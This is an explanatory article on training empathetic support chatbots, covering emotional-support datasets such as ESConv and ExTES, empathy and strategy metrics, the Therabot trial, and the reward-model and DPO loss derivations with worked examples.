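# Preference training for empathetic and supportive chatbots: what reward models and direct preference optimisation add to supervised fine-tuning

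## What is a supportive chatbot trained to do, and how is a good reply measured?

A supportive chatbot is a program that talks with people about personal difficulties, to comfort them and help them think about what to do. Most current ones run on large language models, which generate text one word or word fragment at a time. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that nearly a quarter of US adults turn to language models for mental health support. Developers usually train a general model for this work on examples of good replies. A newer approach adds comparisons between replies, and researchers disagree about how much these contribute beyond what more or better examples would achieve.

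Suppose a user writes, "I failed my nursing exam for the second time and I can't face telling my parents." One reply is, "Failing again after all that work must hurt. What are you most afraid your parents will say?" Another is, "Make a study plan, book the next sitting and tell your parents tonight so it's over with." The first reply expresses empathy by showing an understanding of what the user is going through and asking to learn more, while the second goes straight to advice. Asking a question, naming a feeling and making a suggestion are examples of what researchers call support strategies.

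In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers show the model the user's message with the exploring reply and train it to reproduce that reply. SFT doesn't use the advice reply. Preference training uses both replies to the message as a preference pair, with one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. Developers can use many such pairs to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any reply a numerical score, and then adjust the chatbot to produce replies that score higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot on the pairs without a separate reward model. Either way, the chatbot learns the standard that a person or program used to choose between the replies.

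### The emotional support task and its datasets

*Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) defined the task that most research on supportive chatbots uses. A user has a problem and a negative emotion, and rates the emotion's intensity from 1 to 5. The supporter, who knows none of this at the start, has to identify the problem, comfort the user and then offer suggestions or information. The conversation counts as effective if the emotion is less intense by the end.

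Liu and colleagues had in mind the support that friends, relatives or peers give, not professional counselling. They adapted their three stages (exploration, comforting and action) from the psychologist Clara Hill's theory of helping skills. Hill's middle stage is insight, in which the helper leads people to reinterpret their own behaviour and feelings, but Liu and colleagues thought this too risky for inexperienced supporters and replaced it with comforting. The order of the stages is flexible, but they warn that irrelevant advice from a supporter who has not yet explored the problem can offend or even harm. By that standard the study plan comes too early, though it might be what the student needs ten minutes into the conversation.

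The framework has eight strategies. The sample replies to the nursing student below are illustrative, and the shares come from Liu and colleagues' count of 14,855 supporter messages.

| Strategy | What the supporter does | Possible reply | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Asks about the problem | "What happened when you told them last time?" | 20.9% |
| Restatement or paraphrasing | Puts the user's account more concisely | "So the exam is one worry and your parents are another." | 5.9% |
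| Reflection of feelings | Names what the user feels | "You sound ashamed as well as disappointed." | 7.8% |
| Self-disclosure | Shares a similar experience or emotion | "I failed my driving test and hid it for weeks." | 9.4% |
| Affirmation and reassurance | Points to strengths, encourages | "You went back after the first failure. That took nerve." | 16.1% |
| Providing suggestions | Proposes a step without giving orders | "Could you tell one parent first?" | 15.6% |
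| Information | Offers facts or resources | "Some colleges go through failed papers with students." | 6.1% |
| Others | Exchanges pleasantries, and anything else | "I'm glad you wrote." | 18.1% |

To collect conversations of this kind, Liu and colleagues recruited crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Would-be supporters had to complete a tutorial and pass an exam, and only 425 of 5,449 applicants passed. Supporters picked a strategy before writing each message, and after every two messages they received, help-seekers rated how helpful the messages were. The resulting dataset, ESConv, had 1,053 conversations in the original paper. Later work generally uses the released version, which *Improving Multi-turn Emotional Support Dialogue Generation with Lookahead Strategy Planning* (2022) describes as having 1,300 conversations and 38,350 utterances, or about 30 utterances per conversation.

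In the original ESConv set, help-seekers' average emotional intensity fell from 4.04 before the conversation to 2.14 after it. The drop partly reflects selection, because Liu and colleagues included a fall of at least one point among their criteria for keeping a conversation. ESConv therefore contains mostly conversations that went well, which makes it suitable as a set of examples to imitate, but it cannot show how often trained crowdworkers succeed.

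An older dataset, EmpatheticDialogues, covers only empathetic responding, which Liu and colleagues treat as one component of emotional support. Rashkin, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*, paired up 810 US crowdworkers. In each pair, the speaker chose an emotion word and described a time when they had felt that way. The listener saw neither the word nor the description and had to respond to what the speaker said. The 24,850 conversations cover 32 emotions in nearly equal amounts, including pride, gratitude and joy as well as fear and grief. They average 4.31 utterances, which is enough to acknowledge a feeling but hardly enough to work through a problem. The dataset therefore gives a model many examples of replies like "oh no, that's scary" and very few of listeners helping someone decide what to do next.

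### Scoring a reply by itself

The simplest automatic scores count the words that a chatbot's reply shares with the reply a human supporter gave at the same point in the conversation. Ye, Xiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Generic Empathy to Personalized Emotional Support* that these scores suit the task badly, because many different replies to the same message can be good. For example, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of BlenderBot, a small chatbot, on ESConv, and one version also learned to choose a strategy before writing. That version scored slightly lower on one standard measure of word overlap (5.35 against 5.45), but people who chatted with both preferred it overall by 51 to 34.

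EPITOME, a framework by Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020), in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, scores empathy itself. It has three dimensions, each rated 0 for absent, 1 for weak and 2 for strong:

- Emotional reactions express the supporter's own warmth or concern. "Everything will be fine" is weak, and "I feel really sad for you" is strong.
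- Interpretations communicate an understanding of the user's feelings or experience. "I understand how you feel" is weak because it does not say what the feeling is. "This must be terrifying" is strong.
- Explorations probe for what the user has not said. "What happened?" is weak, and "Are you feeling alone right now?" is strong because it is specific.

By these definitions, the exploring reply to the nursing student scores 4 out of 6: 2 for interpretation, 2 for exploration and 0 for emotional reaction. The study plan scores 0, because under EPITOME a reply that only gives advice shows no empathy. Sharma and colleagues trained eight crowdworkers to label 10,143 pairs of posts and responses with these scores, then trained a model to predict the labels, so researchers can now score replies in bulk. But the total measures only expressed empathy, so a chatbot can score 6 out of 6 even when the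 user wanted only the date of the next sitting.

Strategy accuracy and strategy bias compare the chatbot's choices with those of the ESConv supporters. *Can Large Language Models be Good Emotional Supporter?* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) measured accuracy with the F1 score, averaged over the eight strategies. The F1 score for a strategy combines how often the model is right when it picks that strategy with how often it picks the strategy when the supporter did. For bias, the paper treated each mismatch as a win for the model's chosen strategy over the supporter's, and used these wins to calculate a preference value for each strategy, scaled so that the average is 1. A value above 1 means that the model favours the strategy. The bias score is the standard deviation of the eight values, so a model that favours no strategy scores 0.

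*DecoupledESC* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's replies with those of human supporters. In one random sample of 500 turns, the humans asked a question 93 times and offered affirmation and reassurance 89 times, while the model did so 135 and 49 times respectively. The model's preference value was 1.78 for questions and 0.51 for affirmation and reassurance.

On Kang and colleagues' measures, ChatGPT scored 13.5 out of 100 for accuracy and 1.38 for bias, improving to 21.1 and 0.36 when a separately fine-tuned model chose the strategy for it. Even 21.1 is low, partly because accuracy is measured against a single crowdworker's choice at each turn. According to *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026), 17.7% of ESConv's supporter utterances combine two or more strategies, and a strategy that the supporter did not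 choose may have worked as well. The bias measure is somewhat better supported, because people who evaluated replies in Kang and colleagues' study gave higher scores where bias was lower. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations*, still named poor strategy choice and strategy bias as the main weaknesses of language models in this task.

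### Comparing replies, and checking the judges

A win rate is the share of comparisons in which judges prefer one model's reply to another's. When Liu and colleagues had people chat with BlenderBot before and after fine-tuning on ESConv, the fine-tuned version won 73 comparisons out of 100 and lost 20. Its win rate is 73% if the seven ties are included in the total and 78% if they are not. Including ties can even change which side seems to be ahead. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark, compares human and model replies to the same ESConv conversations. Human raters chose the model's reply in 46.8% of cases and the human's in 35.8%, and called the rest ties. With ties included, the model's win rate is below half, even though raters chose its replies more often than the human ones.

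A win rate also depends on which replies are being compared. In *HEART*, the replies that the original ESConv supporters wrote won just 11.2% of their comparisons against models such as GPT-5 and newly written human replies. An SFT model that imitated ESConv perfectly would therefore produce replies that present-day judges seldom choose.

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so many studies use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares replies in a person's place. Across 1,125 comparisons in *HEART*, LLM judges agreed with human raters 78.7% of the time, almost as often as human raters agreed with one another (79.5%). When the judges disagreed with people, they tended to favour warm replies that had little to do with the particular conversation, so a chatbot trained on their judgements could learn to give generic sympathy.

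Percentage agreement overstates how well raters agree, because two people answering at random would still agree fairly often. Kappa corrects for this. *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries* (Randhawa, Raza and colleagues, 2026) had two trained annotators judge whether each of 1,296 patient queries called for an emotional reaction from the doctor. They agreed on 981 queries, or 75.7%. Given how often each answered yes, they would have agreed on about 49.3% by chance. Their agreement exceeded chance by 26.4 percentage points, out of a possible 50.7 (100 minus 49.3). Kappa is 26.4 divided by 50.7, or 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

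The correction for chance lowers the score most when one answer dominates. If two raters each call 90% of replies supportive, they will agree on 82% by chance, so an actual agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17. Kappa values in this field vary considerably. They averaged 0.69 for Sharma and colleagues' trained crowdworkers on EPITOME, but ranged from 0.26 on understanding to 0.58 on safety for the 15 people with counselling backgrounds who ranked dialogues for *ESCoT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

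### Four things a score may measure

High agreement shows that raters share a standard, but not which one. That standard could be what an outside observer calls empathetic, what the recipient feels, what a clinician would approve, or whether the person is better off later.

With EPITOME, *HEART* and nearly all LLM judges, an observer outside the conversation rates how supportive a reply is. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the empathy a reply expresses may differ from the empathy its recipient perceives. They measured expression because asking distressed people for ratings is difficult and ethically risky, and because psychotherapy research links expressed empathy with good outcomes.

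ESConv records recipients' own reactions through their helpfulness ratings and the change in their emotional intensity. Sharma and colleagues also found indirect signs of recipients' reactions on TalkLife, a peer-support platform, where responses with strong explorations drew 44% fewer likes from the people they addressed than responses with none, but 47% more replies. The question to the nursing student would count as empathy under EPITOME, but a reward model trained on likes might well score it down. These are correlations, and people may simply not think to "like" a question. Even so, training would push a chatbot towards such questions or away from them depending on the signal chosen.

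Clinicians may not approve of a reply that matches the training data or that lay raters find helpful. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) notes that self-disclosure is common in peer support, while professional counselling norms discourage it. Nearly a tenth of the supporter messages in ESConv use it, so a model that closely matches the dataset's strategies will depart from professional practice and will have to invent personal experiences to disclose. Chi and colleagues had GPT-5.6 answer Reddit posts in the role of a friend or of a therapist. The friend replies more often endorsed the poster's view of what had happened and who was to blame, and less often offered another way of seeing it. Lay raters found the two kinds about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. They also missed 12 of the 30 instances of endorsement that two clinically trained annotators had both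 marked. The sample is small, and the annotators' kappa on endorsement was only 0.40, so the clinical standard is also uncertain. Endorsement is not always a mistake, since some people really have been treated unfairly.

Finding out whether a person is better off later requires a follow-up measurement. Chi and colleagues studied replies, not outcomes for the people who might receive them. ESConv's final rating comes minutes after the conversation, too early to record how it goes if the nursing student tells their parents tonight. Chi and colleagues do cite a longer study, a two-week randomised trial of Woebot, a chatbot that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy, which found reduced self-reported symptoms of depression. Follow-up is especially important because people act on what chatbots tell them. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) cites a large randomised trial in which up to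 79% of participants followed a language model's advice after a single 20-minute session, even on high-stakes decisions that were hard to reverse.

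## How far does more supervised fine-tuning data take a supportive chatbot?

Supervised fine-tuning works through a reply one word at a time. Suppose the training example is the reply to the nursing student that begins "Failing again after all that work must hurt." At each point the model gives a probability to every word that could come next. The loss adds up how improbable the model found the words that actually came:

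loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Here x is the conversation so far and y₁ to yₙ are the words of the reference reply from the dataset. If the model gives "hurt" a probability of 5%, that word adds 3.0 to the loss (with natural logarithms). At 50%, it adds 0.7. Training adjusts the model to minimise the average loss per reply across the dataset.

The probabilities sum to 1, so raising the probability of "hurt" lowers the total probability of the other words. Each training step pushes down a rival word's raw score in proportion to the probability the model gave it. Suppose the model gave "sting" and "mean" a probability of 20% each. "Must sting" is as kind as "must hurt", while "must mean" could be the start of "must mean nursing isn't for you". SFT pushes both words down equally, because the loss doesn't account for one alternative being worse than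 another. A preference pair with the "nursing isn't for you" reply marked as rejected would at least identify it as the worse one.

### What the model inherits from its examples

The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the dataset. If 40% of supporters in situations like the student's ask a question, 35% reassure and 25% make a suggestion, a model that has learned this perfectly will use the strategies in those proportions, regardless of which would help this student most. If the chatbot always chooses its most likely option, it will ask a question every time. Strategy bias can arise this way. But fine-tuning can also reduce it when the corpus is more balanced than the starting model, as happened when a fine-tuned model chose ChatGPT's strategies for it.

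Generic comfort has a similar cause. "That must be really hard" fits thousands of messages, far more than a specific question such as "What are you most afraid your parents will say?" When no specific reply is clearly likely, the model assigns the most probability to the phrase that many training examples share.

The loss also gives poor replies in the dataset the same weight as good ones, and it trains the model to reproduce accidents of data collection. In *AUGESC*, Zheng, Sabour and colleagues (2022) looked for words that were unusually common in ESConv compared with their own dataset. "Pandemic", "covid" and "zoom" ranked high because the crowdworkers talked in 2020 and 2021. The top 30 also included "mturk" (short for the crowdwork platform Mechanical Turk) and "survey", and a chatbot that brings up surveys would not help a nursing student.

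More conversations of the same kind would help a model learn what supporters do in different situations, but these limits would remain because the supporters would still behave the same way.

### More dialogues, better dialogues, or the model's own best replies

Developers can scale up supervised fine-tuning in three ways. One is to add dialogues, which exposes the model to situations that a small corpus may barely cover, such as the death of a pet or a dispute with neighbours.

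Improving the training dialogues changes what the model imitates. In *Distilling Empathy from Large Language Models* (2025), a large model rewrites the reply in each existing dialogue, and a small model then trains on the results. One prompt is meant to increase affective empathy, meaning feeling what the other person feels, and another is meant to increase compassionate empathy, which includes being moved to help.

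In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model writes several replies to each message, a person or an LLM judge picks the best, and the model trains on that reply with the ordinary SFT loss. Suppose one in ten of a model's replies to the nursing student is good. If it writes eight independently, the chance that at least one is good is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. If the judge recognises the good replies, the model can train on them far more often than it writes them.

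Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is also the fairest baseline for preference training. If a DPO model beats a model trained on ESConv, the preferred replies in the DPO pairs may simply have been better than the crowdworkers' replies, and SFT on the preferred replies alone might have done just as well. This is plausible because raters with counselling backgrounds ranked ChatGPT-written dialogues above ESConv's on nearly every dimension when Zhang and colleagues built *ESCoT*. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning and DPO can use the same messages, candidate replies and judge, so that the only extra information DPO has is the rejected replies. If DPO still wins, the model has probably learned something from them.

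Reward models and direct preference optimisation both depend on the chatbot producing at least one good candidate reply. If it never does, someone has to write the good reply, which gives supervised fine-tuning on expert-written examples the advantage.

### Growing the datasets

Most of the effort in this field has gone into adding dialogues. ESConv was slow and expensive to collect, so Zheng, Sabour and colleagues used a language model to write more. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on just 100 ESConv conversations. The model then completed each of 8,950 opening posts about negative emotions from EmpatheticDialogues ten times. Simple rules removed unfinished, lopsided or unusually short texts, leaving about 65,000 of the 89,500 dialogues. College students rated a sample of these slightly below ESConv for helpfulness (2.12 against 2.23 out of 3), with a larger gap for coherence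 (2.19 against 2.42). In one generated dialogue, the user mourned a dog they had raised for 14 years, then gave its age as 13.

The dialogues were still useful for training. Zheng, Sabour and colleagues fine-tuned BlenderBot on 1,100 ESConv conversations, then trained a copy further on AugESC. Sixty people each discussed a problem of their choice with both versions. They preferred the AugESC version overall by 58% to 28%, and by 58% to 15% for its suggestions. This is good evidence that more dialogues can help, because both versions started from the same model and real users judged them. But AugESC also covers many everyday topics that are rare in ESConv, such as cars, houses and the police, so the gain may come from variety as much as from quantity. On held-out ESConv conversations, the extra training hardly changed word overlap with the human replies.

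Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Building Emotional Support Chatbots in the Era of LLMs*, had ChatGPT write both sides of each conversation. They began with 87 hand-edited example dialogues covering 36 kinds of problem, then used the first thousand or so generated dialogues as examples for further rounds. Reviewers had to correct fewer than 10% of the results. The finished dataset, ExTES, has 11,177 dialogues and cost about $210 in OpenAI fees.

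Zheng, Liao and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, on either ESConv or ExTES. Fifty students preferred the ExTES version by 51% to 21%. The experiment cannot show how much the quantity of data matters, although the researchers interpreted it that way, because ExTES differs from ESConv in more than size. It has about ten times as many dialogues, but also a different author, more topics and longer messages (26 words on average against 18). A second comparison used the same dialogues for both versions and varied only whether the model also learned to use strategy labels. Users preferred the version with labels by 42% to 14% overall, but preferred the other version for comforting by 47% to 25%. Changing what a model learns from the same dialogues can therefore have a large effect, and can make a chatbot better at one part of support and worse at another.

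Training on ExTES also passes on ChatGPT's habits. Emotional validation, affirmation and reflective statements make up just over half of the strategies in ExTES, while clarification accounts for 2.9%, far below the share of questions in ESConv. The two sets of categories do not match exactly, but a model trained on ExTES will probably learn to validate more and ask less than one trained on ESConv. Zheng, Liao and colleagues also note that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with human preferences. A model that imitates ChatGPT's replies therefore gets some of the effects of preference training indirectly, and its behaviour should not be attributed to SFT alone.

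Chinese-language projects also used generated data. SMILE had ChatGPT expand single question-and-answer exchanges into full conversations. SoulChat (2023) used a similar approach to build more than two million training samples, but each sample is one reply with the conversation before it, so the total is not comparable with a count of dialogues. The survey *From Pattern Recognizers to Personalized Companions* (2026) gives the sizes of SMILE and the two 2025 datasets below.

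| Dataset | Year | Dialogues | Where the supporter's replies come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv | 2021 | 1,300 | Trained crowdworkers |
| AugESC | 2022 | 65,000 | GPT-J, after fine-tuning on 100 ESConv dialogues |
| ExTES | 2023 | 11,177 | ChatGPT, starting from 87 edited examples |
| SMILE | 2023 | 55,165 | ChatGPT, expanding single exchanges |
| PsyDial | 2025 | 2,382 | Real counsellors, edited to fit new client messages |
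| CPsDD | 2025 | 68,136 | Fully synthetic |

*PsyDial* is much smaller than most of the generated sets because it starts from real counselling. Qiu and Lan (2025) wanted to use private text sessions without exposing the clients. According to *Right Destination, Wrong Journey*, their method keeps the counsellor's side and has a language model write a new client, based on a different person's post. The model sees the whole masked dialogue as it writes, including the counsellor's later messages, and then adjusts the counsellor's messages to fit. Some of the rapport is therefore an artefact, because the model wrote the client's words to suit the counsellor's next reply. Real clients' messages will not be tailored in this way to the replies of a chatbot trained on these dialogues.

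Qiu and Lan tested their models on 101 dialogues collected from professional counselling books. The models outperformed the baselines, and counselling experts judged their chatbot's responses to be higher in quality. This suggests that a few thousand dialogues based on real practice can be more useful than a much larger generated set, but the comparison did not separate the effect of the dialogues' source from that of their length, which averages 37.8 turns.

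### Looking for the point of diminishing returns

The best way to find out how far more data helps would be to train the same model on different amounts of the same kind of dialogue and have people rate the support at each size. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment for supportive chatbots. The closest is in *Mind2*, where Hong, Oyshi and colleagues (2025) trained a small version of BlenderBot on increasing shares of ESConv. They also gave the model terms that a language model had extracted from the conversation, such as what each speaker seemed to expect of the other. The full training set has about 910 conversations under the standard split.

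| Share of training data | Strategy F1 (higher is better) | Perplexity (lower is better) | Word overlap, BLEU-2 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25.2 | 11.7 | 13.4 |
| 25% | 26.5 | 10.6 | 13.5 |
| 50% | 29.5 | 9.7 | 16.7 |
| 75% | 31.5 | 9.2 | 18.9 |
| 100% | 33.0 | 8.8 | 20.1 |

All three scores were still improving when the model was trained on 100% of the data, though beyond the 25% mark each further quarter helped less than the one before. Going from 25% to 50% added 3.2 points of word overlap, the next quarter added 2.2 and the last added 1.2. This suggests that even a small model could benefit from more data than ESConv contains.

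But perplexity only measures how well the model predicts ESConv's replies. It is the exponential of the average SFT loss per word, so a value of 8.8 means that the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 8.8 equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better imitation, but not necessarily better support. In AugESC, users clearly preferred the model trained on more data even though its perplexity on ESConv was slightly worse (11.5 against 11.2). Hong and colleagues also made five passes through the data at every size, so the model with 10% of the data got only about a tenth as much training as the model with all of it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the additional training rather than the additional conversations.

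Other kinds of dialogue do show a plateau. *PFDial* (2025) trained models to follow flowcharts in conversation, using between 100 and 12,705 examples. A 7-billion-parameter model passed 90% accuracy with 800 examples, and returns diminished after about 3,000. Supportive chatbots could need a very different number, because a distressed person's message usually has many good replies, while a flowchart has a correct next step.

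Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DemMA*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model, on generated conversations between caregivers and people with dementia. Performance rose as the conversations went from short to medium length, then levelled off. A wider range of topics mainly improved medical consistency and the realism of the memory problems. Very little of this transfers to supportive chatbots, although the setting sounds closer to emotional support. The model plays the patient, so it scores higher for convincing forgetfulness and repetition, which would be faults in a supporter. They also varied the number of turns per conversation, not the number of conversations. At most, their result suggests that widening the range of topics may help more than lengthening the conversations.

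### Therabot: expert-written dialogues in a clinical trial

The strongest evidence for better dialogues comes from Therabot, a therapy chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College have been developing since 2019. Its senior researcher, Nicholas Jacobson, described three attempts at training data in a podcast interview, Depresh Mode's *Ep. 209 Nicholas Jacobson* (2025). The team first used posts from online peer-support forums. When someone told this model that they were depressed and asked what to do, it replied that it was too depressed to get out of bed. The team then tried transcripts of psychotherapy training videos. That model answered "Mm-hm" and within a few turns blamed the user's problems on their mother, although nobody had mentioned her.

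Both models had imitated their data well, but it was the wrong data, so the team began writing its own. Experts wrote conversations based on treatments that had worked in randomised trials, and a second expert reviewed each one before it entered the training set. By Jacobson's count, over 100 people had spent more than 100,000 hours on this work. The share of replies that were personalised and acceptable rose from about one in ten with the training videos to nine in ten with the expert-written dialogues. The change in data may not explain all of that rise, since language models were also improving during those years.

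Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau later tested Therabot in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. Through advertisements on Meta's platforms, they recruited 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), the app prompted users to talk during the first four weeks, and they could still start conversations themselves during the next four. They used it for six hours on average. After eight weeks, symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% for depression and 31% for anxiety, and concerns about weight and body image by 19%. Users also rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as patients rate theirs with human therapists.

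Those percentages compare users with their own starting point, and some people on a waiting list improve too. Jacobson says the differences between the groups were also large, similar to those for the best in-person therapy. Because the comparison group was on a waiting list, the trial cannot separate the benefit of Therabot's training from the benefit of having any responsive program to talk to. Staff also monitored every message in near real time and were ready to step in, which an ordinary app would not offer. Valley News (2026) reported in August that Therabot was still not available to the public.

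Accounts of Therabot's training consistently describe SFT. Jacobson told Hepburn, in *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now*, that the team used supervised fine-tuning on expert data and that the trial used two open models, Falcon and Llama 2. The review *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* identifies these as the 7-billion-parameter Falcon and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, and says the team fine-tuned them with QLoRA, which saves computing resources by training only a small number of added parameters. The review describes the data as transcripts of therapy sessions, but Jacobson and Psychiatric News (2025) say they were simulated sessions developed by experts.

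None of these accounts mentions a preference-training stage, but Therabot may still have had preference training. Meta released Llama 2 both as a base model and as a chat version already trained on human preferences, and Jacobson did not specify which one the team used.

If the team started from the base model, the trial shows that a supportive chatbot can help people without preference training. If they started from the chat version, it still suggests that developers need not collect preference pairs specifically about emotional support. The trial cannot show whether such pairs would have helped, because no group used a version trained on them. Comparative judgement also shaped Therabot's data, since the second expert decided which dialogues were good enough to include. SFT used only the dialogues that passed, so the model learned nothing from those that failed.

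A more recent pilot trial has a control group that the Therabot trial lacked. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* compares a chatbot trained to deliver solution-focused brief therapy, a chatbot based on ChatGPT-4o without that training, and a group that only fills in assessments. This design can separate the benefit of specialised training from the benefit of talking to any chatbot. It wouldn't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference training, because OpenAI had used human preferences to train GPT-4o.

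Cost may be the better argument for preference training here. Few developers can afford 100,000 hours of work on dialogues, and an expert can usually choose between two replies faster than they can write a good one. If a model learns as much from each choice as from a written example, developers could get much more training from the same amount of expert time by collecting preference pairs.

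## How do reward models and direct preference optimisation learn from comparisons?

A rater's choice between two replies contains less information than a written example. It shows which reply the rater preferred, but not by how much or why. With enough choices, developers can still estimate numerical scores for the replies that would explain those choices, much as chess ratings are estimated from wins and losses.

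### From choices to scores

The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each reply has a hidden score, and that the chance of a rater preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the scores, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%.

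To build a reward model, developers usually take the SFT model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. They then train it on preference pairs with this loss:

reward-model loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The conversation is x, the preferred reply is y⁺, the rejected reply is y⁻, and r is the reward model's score. Suppose the model gives 1.2 to the reply that asks the nursing student about her parents and −0.3 to the study plan. The gap is 1.5, which gives a predicted probability of about 82% that a rater will prefer the question. If the rater prefers the question, the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. If the rater prefers the study plan, the loss is 1.70, and training changes the scores much more. Pairs that the model already predicts well therefore have little influence on training.

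*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI collected pairs faster for InstructGPT by having labellers rank four to nine replies to each prompt. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted when OpenAI shuffled them together as if they were separate examples. OpenAI solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt in a single step.

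The scores have no natural zero. Adding 10 to every reply's score doesn't change the predicted preferences, so OpenAI shifted the scores until the labellers' own example replies averaged 0. For the same reason, a comparison cannot show that both replies are bad. A rater who has to choose between the study plan and "Maybe nursing isn't for you" will probably pick the study plan, and its score will rise.

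Bradley–Terry also can't distinguish raters who are nearly indifferent from raters who strongly disagree with each other, which matters for emotional support. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the question to the study plan. The model fits a score gap of 0.41 whether every rater was nearly indifferent or 60% strongly wanted to talk and 40% strongly wanted a plan. A chatbot trained on these scores will lean towards the question for everyone.

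### Earning a higher score without drifting too far

A reward model is reliable only for replies similar to those in its training data. A chatbot that did nothing but maximise the score could drift towards strange replies that the reward model overrates, or settle on one high-scoring reply for every user. The standard objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

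maximise the average of r(x, y) − β log[p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)]

The average covers many conversations x and the replies y that the chatbot writes. The chatbot gives reply y the probability p(y | x), and the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the SFT model, gives it p_ref(y | x). The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a reply 20 times as probable as under the reference model, the logarithm of this ratio is 3.0, and with β at 0.1 the reply loses 0.3 points of reward. The average of this logarithm over the chatbot's replies is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

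### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to pursue this objective without training a separate reward model. They began by working out what the best possible chatbot would be for a given reward. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into a quantity to minimise, the average of log[p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)] − r(x, y)/β. Now define a new set of probabilities:

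p*(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of p_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over every possible reply, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting p* into the quantity to minimise gives the average of log[p(y | x) / p*(y | x)], minus log Z(x). The chatbot has no effect on Z(x), so only the average needs to be minimised. This average is a KL divergence, which is zero when p equals p* and positive otherwise, so the best chatbot is p*.

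This chatbot reweights the reference model's replies according to their rewards. Suppose only two replies exist, and the reference model asks the question 20% of the time and gives the study plan 80% of the time. With rewards of 1.2 for the question and −0.3 for the plan, the best chatbot asks the question 53% of the time if β is 1, 83% if β is 0.5, and almost always if β is 0.1. Nobody can do this calculation for real replies, because Z(x) covers every text the model could write.

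Rafailov and colleagues avoided the problem by solving the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[p*(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same conversation. The term β log Z(x) is the same for both replies, so it cancels:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(β log[p*(y⁺ | x) / p_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log[p*(y⁻ | x) / p_ref(y⁻ | x)])

The last step is to put the chatbot in training, p, in place of p* and adjust it until it predicts the raters' choices as well as possible:

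DPO loss = −log σ(β log[p(y⁺ | x) / p_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log[p(y⁻ | x) / p_ref(y⁻ | x)])

This is the reward-model loss with β log[p / p_ref] as the score, so the chatbot serves as its own reward model. The derivation shows that this loss has the same ideal solution as the objective with a separate reward model, but the two methods can produce different chatbots when the pairs are limited and the network is imperfectly trained.

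### One pair under DPO and under SFT

At the start of training, the chatbot is identical to the reference model, so both log-probability ratios are 0, the predicted preference is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Suppose the log-probability ratio is later +4 for the question and −6 for the study plan. The question is now about 55 times as probable as it was, an average rise of about 27% per word over its 17 words. With β at 0.1, the implied scores are 0.4 and −0.6. The margin of 1.0 gives a predicted preference of 73% and a loss of about 0.31.

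SFT on the same data would include only the preferred reply in its loss. The table compares four possible states of the chatbot, assuming the reference model gives the question a log probability of −30 and the study plan −28.

| State of the chatbot | Log probability, preferred | Log probability, rejected | SFT loss | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −30 | −28 | 30 | 0.69 |
| Preferred up, rejected down | −26 | −34 | 26 | 0.31 |
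| Both up equally | −26 | −24 | 26 | 0.69 |
| Both down, rejected by more | −32 | −44 | 32 | 0.22 |

The SFT loss is 26 in both the second and third states, although in the third the chatbot is still seven times as likely to write the study plan as the question. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, saw this happen with maths problems, where fine-tuning a model on only correct solutions made incorrect ones more probable too. The same could happen with supportive replies, because good and bad ones also share much of their wording.

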